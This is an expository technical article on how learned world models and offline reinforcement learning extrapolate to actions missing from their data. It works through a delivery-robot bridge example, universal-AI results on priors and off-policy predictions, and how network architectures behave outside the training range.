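# Extrapolation beyond observed data in learned world models and offline reinforcement learning

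## What is being asked of a learned model

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that collect reward over time. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out during training. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for accepting that restriction. When patients, students or customers are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and an online learner would test its early, uninformed decisions on real people. Hospitals already have treatment histories and shops have sales logs, but the useful questions tend to concern actions that those records seldom or never show.

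### A bridge that nobody has crossed

In this invented example, a delivery robot starts every trip from a depot where the road forks. Its logs show a thousand trips, all on the longer road and each worth 5. The other road crosses a bridge that nobody has used. If the bridge is strong enough to hold the robot, crossing it is worth 8 because it saves time. If not, the bridge collapses, the trip is worth 0, and the company hauls the robot back to the depot for its next delivery.

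The situation, s, is the robot's position and anything else that bears on the choice (most papers say "state"). The action, a, is taking the road or the bridge, and the reward, r, is the 5, 8 or 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the logs, whether a human dispatcher or an older program applied it. Here the behaviour policy is to take the long road every time. The dataset is the list of logged steps, each containing a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, s′.

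The probability of each logged step is the probability that the behaviour policy chose the recorded action, multiplied by the probability that the world then gave the recorded result. Multiplying these together over all steps gives the probability of the whole log. The two worlds differ only in what follows a crossing, and the log contains no crossings, so every step has the same probability in both worlds, and so does the whole log, even if it covers a million trips. Someone who began by giving the bridge a 50% chance of holding therefore has no reason to change that estimate.

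The decision, however, depends on the probability p that the bridge holds. A crossing is worth 8p on average, which beats the long road only when p is above 5/8. An engineer's inspection could change the estimate of p, but another year of long-road logs could not.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same case in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their learner faces two levers, but the dataset contains pulls of only one, which pays out half the time. They fitted an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same data from different starting points. The models' predictions were close together for the lever in the data, and their spread was about ten times as large for the other lever.

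A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from a situation and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term in this narrow sense, to mean a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while other researchers use it for general-purpose simulators. The robot's problem arises even in the narrow sense, because the model has to return a prediction for the input "depot, bridge".

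The reward from one trip is rarely all that matters, so the field also scores actions by what they lead to. The action value, or Q-value, is the total discounted reward expected after taking an action and then following a policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies each later reward once for every step of delay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets this as if the process had a probability of 1−γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), is ten trips. A robot that always takes the long road collects a discounted total of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50.

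The Bellman equation ties each action value to the next one:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of taking action a in situation s is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next situation, where the policy picks the next action a′. E denotes the average over whatever is random. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge once and takes the long road afterwards. The value of crossing is 8 + 0.9 × 50 = 53 if the bridge holds and 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 if it does not, compared with 50 for staying on the road. Because the robot returns to the depot in both worlds, the logs determine the second term, 45, but not the first, which is the immediate reward for crossing.

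### Three kinds of unseen query

A policy that only repeats the logged behavior will do about as well as that behavior. To do better, it must sometimes act differently, which is why *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole field as "making and answering counterfactual queries". Some of these queries are harder to answer than others. They may concern pairs of situation and action that are merely rare in the data, combine familiar parts in a new way, or fall outside the support, the set of pairs that the data-generating process can produce.

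Collecting more data of the same kind eventually provides evidence about rare pairs, though it is slow and possibly expensive. If the behaviour policy in the example instead sends one trip in a thousand, at random, over the bridge, crossings belong to the support, but a particular dataset may still lack them. A log of a thousand trips has about a 37% chance of containing no crossings, and a log of five thousand has less than a 1% chance. Once crossings appear, the error in an estimated average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of crossings, a rate that *Reinforcement Learning* derives for simple repeated choices. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many crossings, and so about four times as many trips.

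Large models show the same pattern. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks. Its rollouts, or imagined sequences of steps, often looked fluent but drifted from the true dynamics, mostly where the data were thin. The twenty largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the twenty smallest 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang sampled training examples evenly across tasks instead of across frames, their indicators of error fell and the rollouts improved. This added no recordings, so it could work only because the rarely sampled tasks already had some data.

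More data can also mislead if the logs omit something that influenced the choice. Suppose a dispatcher sent robots over the bridge only on calm days, and the logs omit wind. A thousand crossings worth 8 would then be good evidence about calm days, but the model would apply it to storms too. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) calls such an influence an unobserved confounder. In its example, the missing variable is a player's health.

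When a model is asked about a new combination, its data cover each part but include little or nothing about the parts together. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can probably make one with onions and carrots. Suppose the delivery robot's logs show light parcels going over the bridge and heavy ones going by road. The logs may well be enough to predict battery use for a heavy parcel sent over the bridge, if the drain from the load and the drain from the route simply add up. They are not enough to predict whether the bridge will hold, because the effect of the load depends on the bridge.

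*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction exact by comparing the joint support, which is the set of combinations that the training behaviour produces, with the product of the separate supports, which is the set of all combinations that could be assembled from parts seen in training. Two models can agree everywhere on the joint support and still disagree on combinations that are only in the product. Strictly speaking, these combinations are also outside the support, but they are more tractable than the untried bridge because there is evidence about their parts.

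In one of Nam and colleagues' training tasks, an agent pushes a block to a target. One of the new tasks is to steer clear of the block, which takes only familiar movements, but world models that learned from images did badly on it. Nam and colleagues suspect the models learned a shortcut. In the training data, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can fit the data by predicting an approach and ignoring which action it received. When the researchers swapped in other actions, the models' predictions did change less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. When models were given true positions instead of images, planning held up on tasks in free space but got worse on all tasks that need contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

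More data of the same kind may help with a new combination of parts. If the behaviour policy can produce that combination, the data may include a few examples of it. Otherwise, the data only improves the estimates for the individual parts, which helps when the parts act separately or when each outcome depends on just a few of them.

The original bridge is fully outside the support, and more of the same data cannot help because every additional log has the same probability in both worlds. Ni and colleagues explain that observed frequencies determine the fitted model's predictions inside the support, but outside it that model is undefined and a set of plausible worlds all fit the data. A neural network will still output a number for the crossing, based on its inductive bias, which is whatever determines which prediction it makes when the data fit more than one equally well.

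Whether this matters depends on the policy under consideration. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a given policy would meet. The robot's logs fully cover a policy that takes the long road but provide no coverage for one that takes the bridge. In Jiang and Xie's simple version of the coverage requirement, the behaviour policy must give positive probability to every action that the new policy might take. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that changing physical conditions may also take a system outside its training support, even if its policy tries nothing new. The first winter would do this to a robot whose logs run from May to September.

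Much of the field sets aside the hardest case. Levine and colleagues observe that if the dataset never shows the high-reward regions, an algorithm may have no way of discovering them. They then assume adequate coverage, since an offline algorithm cannot make up for missing coverage. That assumption is reasonable for people designing algorithms, but someone deciding about an actual bridge has to check it first.

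### Why trying things out corrects a hopeful guess

Suppose the robot learns online and starts out believing that a crossing is worth 9. It crosses, because 9 is more than the road's 5, then receives 8 or 0 and lowers its estimate. Acting on an overestimate therefore produces the evidence that corrects it. But a robot that starts from 3 will keep to the road, even if the bridge is sound, so it won't discover an underestimate until something makes it experiment. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which acting on the estimates corrects those that are too high and exploration corrects those that are too low.

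In offline training, the optimistic estimate of 9 still makes the agent prefer the bridge, but the agent never crosses it, so the estimate isn't tested until someone deploys the policy. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) warns that the results of this missing self-correction can be catastrophic, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of new state-action pairs and rewards to correct the estimate.

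Ostrovski and colleagues measured how much a learner benefits from choosing its own actions. They trained pairs of learners with identical designs on identical data in identical order, but only the "active" learner in each pair chose the actions. Across 57 Atari games, the passive learner generally failed on the same data from which the active one learned successfully. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than three quarters of situations, on average. Even when the passive learner started as an exact copy of a trained agent and continued training on data from that agent's frozen policy, its play deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games, because any number of samples from one policy provides little information about the actions that policy avoids. Letting the passive learner generate 10–20% of its own data narrowed the gap substantially, and a half-and-half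 mixture closed it.

Learning online does not guarantee that errors get corrected. *DisCor* (2020), which studies this "corrective feedback" directly, reports that some online learners lack it in practice, and links its absence to unstable learning even when the stored data contain every possible transition. Still, an online robot has the chance to discover an error by making a single trip, which the offline robot does not.

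### Two uses of one dataset

One way for a learner to use its logs is to learn action values directly. It adjusts its estimates until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree on the logged steps, then chooses the action with the highest value. It can estimate the value of crossing a bridge, for example, without predicting what will happen to the bridge. But the right-hand side of the equation includes the value of a next action, which may be missing from the data. The resulting errors in the learned values are called extrapolation error.

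Or it can learn a world model and plan in it, by running candidate policies through imagined trips and keeping the one that scores best. An engineer can then check whether the predicted crossing is plausible, but selecting by score is a weak point. *Towards Safe World Models* describes how the model first extrapolates the consequences of an unsupported action and the planner then ranks the result. A search for high scores therefore tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation.

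Deciding whether to cross the bridge requires first choosing a model, then checking which of its predictions the data support, and only then learning action values or planning, with some guard against error. The answer has to be tested before anyone relies on it. If it is still unclear whether to cross, someone has to collect the missing data.

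## The limit set by the data: what an ideal predictor believes about actions never taken

The robot's logs do not show how strong the bridge is, but a better learner might be able to infer it from the same thousand trips. The theory of universal artificial intelligence studies an ideal learner, which has unlimited computing power and considers every possible explanation from the start. Its results distinguish the errors that more data and computing power would remove from those that would remain even with both.

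### A predictor that weighs every computable explanation

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. After each observation, the method multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, and then rescales the weights. It then predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) connects the method to Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that might still be true.

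An agent needs hypotheses about what its actions do. In this theory an environment takes the actions so far and returns probabilities for the next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The mixture ξ averages over all computable environments:

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | a)

Here e is a sequence of percepts, a is the sequence of actions that led to them, and w(ν) is the starting weight of environment ν. AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans with this mixture. It considers all possible future actions and percepts and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so researchers use it as an ideal against which to compare agents they can build.

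The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. A bad choice of machine makes predictions only a little worse, but it can make an agent act much worse.

### A bound on errors along one path

Suppose the true environment, μ, is one of the hypotheses. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so the probability that ξ gives to any history is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two therefore never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, however long the history grows. On average, that logarithm is a sum of one contribution per step, and each contribution is at least as large as the squared difference between the two predictions at that step. This gives the bound that Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,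 use in their proofs:

Σₜ E[ (μ's prediction at step t − ξ's prediction at step t)² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

If the shortest description of the environment takes 100 bits, the squared errors over the infinite future add up to at most about 69 on average, so the squared error can reach 0.01 on no more than about 6,900 steps. For a sequence without randomness, Leike bounds the number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 per bit of the program that generates it, or about 139 for 100 bits. Both bounds are small for a learner that starts out knowing nothing about its environment, but neither determines when the errors will occur.

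The E in the formula is an average over the histories that μ produces in response to the actions taken. At each step, the formula compares the two predictions for the action the agent took. If the robot takes the long road, no term of the sum includes the prediction for the bridge. Researchers call this an off-sequence prediction, a belief about what would have followed an action the agent did not take.

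The bound applies to every fixed sequence of actions, including a million trips by road followed by one over the bridge. But the squared error of a single step cannot exceed 2, so a bound of 69 on the total does not limit the error on the first crossing. The mixture may predict a million road trips almost perfectly and still be as wrong as possible about the bridge crossing that follows.

The mixture's prediction may also be right. If the robot has crossed other bridges, short hypotheses about how bridges carry loads will have gained weight, and they apply to the new bridge too. The mixture can therefore learn a good deal about an untried action through general laws. But its prediction isn't guaranteed to be right, because some hypotheses agree with those laws everywhere except on this bridge, and the data cannot lower their weight relative to hypotheses that follow the laws everywhere.

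### The agent learns the value of what it does

Errors in prediction matter to an agent through the values that it calculates from them. Leike proves a result called on-policy value convergence. Let V(π, μ) be the expected discounted reward from now on if the agent follows policy π in environment μ, given the history so far. If π produced that history, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

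as the history grows. The proof is short. A value is an average of bounded rewards, so two environments that give nearly the same probabilities to the future under π must give π nearly the same value. The result holds for any policy, good or bad. It does not make the policy a good one, because some other policy may be worth far more in the true environment. An agent that underestimates that other policy may never follow it and find out.

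AIXI does account for the benefit of finding out. In the bridge example with γ = 0.9, a robot that crosses successfully can keep crossing, for a discounted total of 80. If the bridge collapses, the robot gets 0 for that trip and then returns to the road, for a total of 45. If the bridge holds with probability p, trying it is worth 80p + 45(1 − p), compared with 50 for staying on the road. A far-sighted robot should therefore cross whenever p is above 1/7, compared with 5/8 for a single trip.

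A robot that starts with p = 1/2 crosses the bridge and learns whether it is sound. A robot that starts with p = 1/10 takes the road, and because road trips don't change p, it takes the road on every later delivery too. Its estimate of 50 for the road is always correct, but if the bridge is sound, it could have had 80 by crossing.

### A cliff, and a run of luck

Martin and colleagues study the same effect where the untried action is fatal. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the next percept may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, and prove that an agent maximising reward treats death exactly like entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0.

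In their example, the agent has two actions at every step. One is safe and always leads to the same percept, and the other takes the agent over a cliff and kills it. Compare this environment with one that is identical except that the jump is harmless. AIXI never jumps. Both environments give probability 1 to the percept that follows the safe action, so every step multiplies both weights by the same number. If the odds between them were 3 to 1 at the start, they are still 3 to 1 after a billion steps. The agent becomes certain that it will survive on its present path but learns nothing about whether it could survive the jump.

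The frozen belief does no harm here, because the agent is right to stay away from the edge. But the agent would also stay away in the safe environment, where the jump might lead to something valuable.

When an agent does run real risks, surviving them makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose each step in a risky environment carries a 10% chance of death, and the agent starts by giving equal probability to that environment and to a safe one that otherwise looks the same. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one. An agent that survives them lowers its probability for the risky environment from 50% to about 11%, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%. If the environment is the risky one, the chance of dying at the next step is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove in general that the relative weight of the risky environment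 never rises, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero even when the true risk does not.

The arithmetic is correct Bayesian reasoning. If half of a large number of such agents lived in safe worlds, about 89% of those alive after 20 steps would be in safe worlds. The survivors in the risky worlds are still badly overconfident, because only dying could have corrected them, and they can't learn from that. Similarly, if a company keeps logs only from robots that came back, a dangerous route looks safer in the logs than it is, and adding more logs of the same kind makes the error worse.

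Even the agent's reluctance to jump rests partly on a convention. The theory assigns a reward of 0 when all percepts end, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. But Martin and colleagues show that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will seek death, because 0 is then the best outcome available. Whoever chooses the reward range therefore also determines, perhaps without noticing, how the agent values death relative to survival.

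### A prior that no experience can correct

A starting belief of 1/10 in the bridge is a mild obstacle, since a somewhat higher one would have led the robot to cross. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that starting beliefs can be a much greater obstacle. For any computable policy π, they construct a set of starting weights, which they call the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π yields even modest reward. With rewards and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each line of the construction can be checked by hand.

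1. Choose the policy π, an ordinary mixture ξ and a small number ε. Here π is "always take the long road" and ε is 0.1.
2. Define an environment ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, ν returns a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. A computer can simulate this rule, so ν is a legitimate hypothesis.
3. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight in it, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ.
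4. Consider any history in which the agent has followed π. By construction, ν and ξ give it the same probability. The updated weight of ν is therefore ½ divided by (½ + ε/2), which equals 1/(1 + ε), whatever the length of the history. With ε = 0.1 that is about 0.91.
5. If the agent continues with π, ν and ξ agree on what follows, so the value of continuing is the same as it was under ξ.
6. If the agent deviates, ν contributes nothing. The original mixture contributes at most 1, with a weight of ε/(1 + ε). Deviating is therefore worth at most about 0.091.
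7. As long as π is worth more than ε, following it is the only optimal choice.

Dividing the robot's rewards by 8 puts them on this scale, so that a road trip is worth 0.625 and a successful crossing is worth 1. The table shows what the robot calculates after any number of road trips, once it has learned the reward for taking the road.

| Part of the mixture | Weight | Value of the road | Value of the bridge |
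|---|---|---|---|
| ν: leaving the road leads to hell | 0.909 | 0.625 | 0 |
| ξ: the original mixture | 0.091 | 0.625 | at most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.625 | at most 0.091 |

The robot would try something else only if the road became almost worthless, earning less than 0.8 per delivery on the original scale. It would stay on the road even if the original mixture gave probability 1 to the bridge holding. Leike and Hutter point out that a gambler with such a prior can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something. An agent that earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward does not get stuck, because hell would affect only later rewards, which it ignores.

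One could object that nobody would choose this prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, and suggest using such examples to guide a search for natural universal machines. That search has had little success. One proposal was to average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable average of this kind exists. Another is to accept only machines that a given reference machine can simulate with a short program, but this leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

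The dogmatic prior also does very little harm to prediction. Step 3 multiplies the weight of the true environment by at least ε/2, or 1/20. This adds ln 20, or about 3 units of squared error, to the error bound, so the total for a 100-bit environment rises from about 69 to about 72. The invariance theorem for prediction covers this case, since it shows that changing the universal machine changes the bound by a constant. Leike notes that the constant can be large enough to prevent any useful guarantee over a finite period, but even a terrible machine leads to correct predictions eventually. Leike and Hutter prove that no such theorem can hold for AIXI's actions, and the same kind of change can make an agent lose almost all the reward it might have earned, forever.

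The difference arises because an agent's actions affect which data it sees. A pure predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can learn from each mistake. An agent with a wrong belief about the bridge avoids the one observation that could correct it. A learner trained on a fixed log has the same problem with every action the behaviour policy avoided, because the log doesn't show what those actions would have led to.

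### When the agent does find out

In some classes of environments, a Bayesian agent cannot remain stuck at a suboptimal value. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its value approaches the best possible value in every one of them, without advance knowledge of which is the true one. He proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, so is the policy that plans with a mixture over the class.

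Let Δ be the sum of the good policy's shortfalls from the optimum across all environments, each weighted by the environment's prior. The mixture policy maximises the weighted average of the values, so its weighted shortfall is at most Δ. The true environment μ contributes w(μ) times its shortfall to that total, so the mixture policy's shortfall there is at most Δ/w(μ). If Δ shrinks to zero, so does this shortfall. With a weight of 2^(−100), however, 1/w(μ) is about 10³⁰, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee within any period that matters in practice.

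Hutter works through the case of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every situation infinitely often, so no mistake is final. A good policy for this class acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, or about ten thousand steps in a million, then estimates the environment from the results and exploits the estimate. Its average shortfall shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3).

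The theorem also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as time passes. In the bridge example, a robot with discount factor γ should try the bridge when p is above 5(1 − γ)/(8 − 5γ). That is 1/7 for γ = 0.9, 1/61 for γ = 0.99 and 1/601 for γ = 0.999. If the planning horizon grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, and any robot that gives the bridge some chance of holding will eventually cross. Most reinforcement learning uses a constant discount factor, which does not meet this requirement, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot can stay on the road forever.

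If a collapse instead destroys the robot, crossing is worth 8p/(1 − γ), compared with 5/(1 − γ) for the road. The threshold is then 5/8 for every discount factor, so patience no longer helps. No policy can do well in both worlds, because it would have to cross in one and refrain in the other, and it cannot tell them apart until it crosses. The class of all computable environments contains many traps like this one, so Leike and Hutter conclude that Hutter's theorem does not apply to AIXI in its full generality. Adding deliberate exploration can remove the agent's dependence on the prior, but the agent then risks falling into a trap.

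A learner that must commit to a policy from a fixed dataset, before trying any actions, cannot use the theorem's guarantee. Hutter allows arbitrary past actions, so another policy could have produced the history. But in his proof for ergodic processes with discounting, the good policy ignores that history and begins a new round of random actions, so the guarantee depends on what the agent can still try.

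### Agents that predict their own behaviour

Later work has proposed universal agents that are closer to practical methods, but each still has the gap between taken and untaken actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with prediction of its own future actions. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies, estimates the value of each available action if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The argument that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI assumed that its own policy was among those it considers and that its behaviour was "reasonable off-policy", a condition on situations that its own policy would not produce.

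In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) constructed a class of policies that satisfies the assumption about self-knowledge. They did not do the same for the off-policy condition, which they called slightly unnatural, and they noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended self-prediction to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. If the true world is among its hypotheses, such an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, when several of these agents interact, each ends up acting nearly optimally by its own beliefs. Because the guarantee is relative to those beliefs,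 it does not show that the actions an agent does not choose are actually worse.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a fixed share of random choices. If AIQI's hypotheses include the correct predictor, its designer can set parameters such as the share of random actions so that its value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. With random exploration added, Self-AIXI also comes close to the optimum, and the proof no longer needs the off-policy condition.

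The proof gives a looser bound on prediction errors for paths the agent rarely takes. With two actions and a random choice on 10% of steps, the agent takes each action at least 5% of the time. The bound for an alternative path then becomes 20 times looser for one step, 400 times for two and 8,000 times for three. If the agent never chooses at random, the proof gives no bound.

These guarantees apply while AIQI generates its own history. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI is not self-optimizing when another policy produced the history, even in some cases where a self-optimizing policy exists. For example, the delivery robot's logs might contain crossings, with a second fork beyond the bridge where a direct lane makes the trip worth 8 and a detour makes it worth 2. If the old dispatcher nearly always chose the detour, AIQI would learn that crossing is followed by a reward of about 2 and would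 keep to the road, which is worth 5. An agent with a model of the environment could combine the crossing with the few recorded uses of the direct lane and find the plan worth 8. AIQI misses this plan, even though the logs contain the information needed to find it, because it has learned the value of the dispatcher's policy instead of its own.

### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

Martin and colleagues caution that the computable agents built in practice may behave differently from the incomputable ones in their theorems. But computable agents still cannot use the log to choose between hypotheses that fit it equally well, because that limit does not depend on the quality of the learner. Two settings of a neural network's parameters that make the same predictions on every logged step get the same training score, even if their predictions differ beyond the log. In Solomonoff's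 mixture, the prior determines the relative weights of such hypotheses. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the initial parameters and the training procedure.

The guarantees carry over much less well, even for actions that the log contains. Value convergence is guaranteed only with endless experience, and a real dataset is finite. The error bound also assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives a version of the bound for a limited set of models, which adds a fixed term for finding the best model in the set to that model's own accumulated error. If even the best model is slightly wrong at every step, the accumulated error can grow without limit.

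A network also lacks the exact posterior, the full set of updated weights over hypotheses. For the untried bridge, the ideal predictor keeps both possibilities and can assign a 10% chance that the bridge holds. A single trained network has one set of parameters and gives one prediction, which may look no different from a prediction based on a thousand crossings. An ensemble recovers part of the missing information. In the two-lever experiment by Ni and colleagues, the models' predictions differed much more for the lever missing from the data. But that spread reflects how the networks happened to be initialized and trained, so there is no general reason to read it as a probability.

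Finally, a network uses the same parameters for seen and unseen cases. One more road trip doesn't change the Bayesian odds between a sound bridge and a weak one, but training a network on that trip can shift its prediction for the bridge, even though the trip gives no evidence about the bridge. This sharing helps when it carries over a real regularity, such as how bridges in general respond to weight. It does harm when the regularity doesn't hold beyond the data, as Nam and colleagues suspected of the models that predicted an approach to the block whatever action they received. The ideal mixture also generalises between cases, but it does so through hypotheses weighted by a stated rule, whereas a network's connection between the road and the bridge depends on design choices that its builders usually made for other reasons.

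## Choosing a model: what networks predict where they have no data

A network's inductive bias depends on its input features (the form in which it receives its inputs) as well as its architecture and training procedure. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of these features with a simple example.

### A sine curve and its near-double

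They trained networks on sin(x) for x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. Within the training window (−π to π), the sine is almost identical to its degree-nine Taylor polynomial. The two differ by only 0.007 at x = π, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Two networks had the same architecture, but one received x as its input and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both were off by about 0.3% inside the window. Beyond it, the average error was 155.9% for the network that received x and stayed at 0.3% for the other.

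Giving a network the sine and cosine of x adds no measurements, but it does add the assumption that the process repeats. The inputs x = 7 and x = 0.72 produce almost the same pair, so predicting at x = 7, outside the observed range, amounts to predicting at x = 0.72, inside it. If the polynomial were the true curve, the same predictions would be off by 99.8%.

More careful testing inside the window may not settle which curve is right. Suppose the observations are noisy, with standard deviation σ, and the two candidate curves typically differ by ε inside the window. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on n observations can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) of picking the right curve, whichever one it is, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1 and a thousand observations, the limit is about 59%, and raising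 it to 95% would take about 50,000 observations. For the robot's bridge, ε is 0, so the limit is 50% for logs of any length.

Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, a single network extrapolates in only one way, which its designer has chosen, knowingly or not. Aguilar and colleagues call this choice a commitment, made up of the input representation, the output representation and the class of functions to fit. Their next example shows why the function class matters too. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of the input and output turns x² into a straight line, and a linear regression on those logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, because nothing in its design made it continue the line.

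### Straight lines and constants

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit's output is flat on one side of a kink and slopes in a straight line on the other, so the network's output can bend only at the kinks and continues in a straight line beyond the outermost one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this straight part usually begins close to the edge of the data. Their proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps on squared error, and in their experiments networks with other depths, widths and learning rates behaved the same way.

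Suppose the delivery robot brakes at a steady 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs x² metres to stop from a speed of x metres per second. Its logs cover speeds up to 3 metres per second. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through this curve in *Exactness at Inference*, with data on [−3, 3]. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the tangent at that point, 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts a stopping distance of 27 metres, but the robot needs 36.

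Networks with other units fail differently. In the same study, a network of sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Of 15 trained networks of GELU units, which are common in transformers, 14 kept growing in both directions. Each GELU unit is flat on one side, but fitting x² generally takes some units that rise to the left and others that rise to the right. At x = 200, one of the 14 returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

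Continuing in a straight line beyond the data is correct where the true function is also linear. A ReLU network with data on both sides of zero recovers |x| and extends it with almost no error. Xu and colleagues also prove that the networks in their theory correctly extend a linear function of several inputs if the training inputs cover every direction. When they held one input constant in the training data, the errors beyond the data became much larger. If every logged trip carried the same load, the robot's model could therefore be wrong about heavier loads even if the effect of load were linear.

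When networks take images or text as input, their predictions often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant is the single answer that would minimise the training error if the network ignored its input, which for squared error is the average outcome in the data. They saw this across eight datasets, three training objectives, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output was dominated by the fixed terms in each layer, which added up to roughly that constant. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

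A constant guess is cautious only if the average outcome is bad or neutral. All the robot's logged trips are worth 5, so a reward model that drifts to the average would predict 5 for the bridge too. Any competent dispatcher's logs have a good average, so such a model would rate unfamiliar actions about as highly as the usual ones. Kang and colleagues chose rewards that made the drift lead to caution. Their classifier predicted the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that has drifted to the averages abstains.

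According to Rocha and colleagues, predictions typically grow without limit when a network predicts a quantity from a few inputs, with no bound on the output and no normalisation. They typically drift towards a constant when the inputs are high-dimensional, the outputs must be probabilities, or the network has normalisation layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves part of this for infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard spread, some datasets make the expected predictions grow without limit, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps them bounded for every dataset. In the paper's small-scale trials, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, as Xu and colleagues had found, while the predictions of normalised networks soon levelled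 off.

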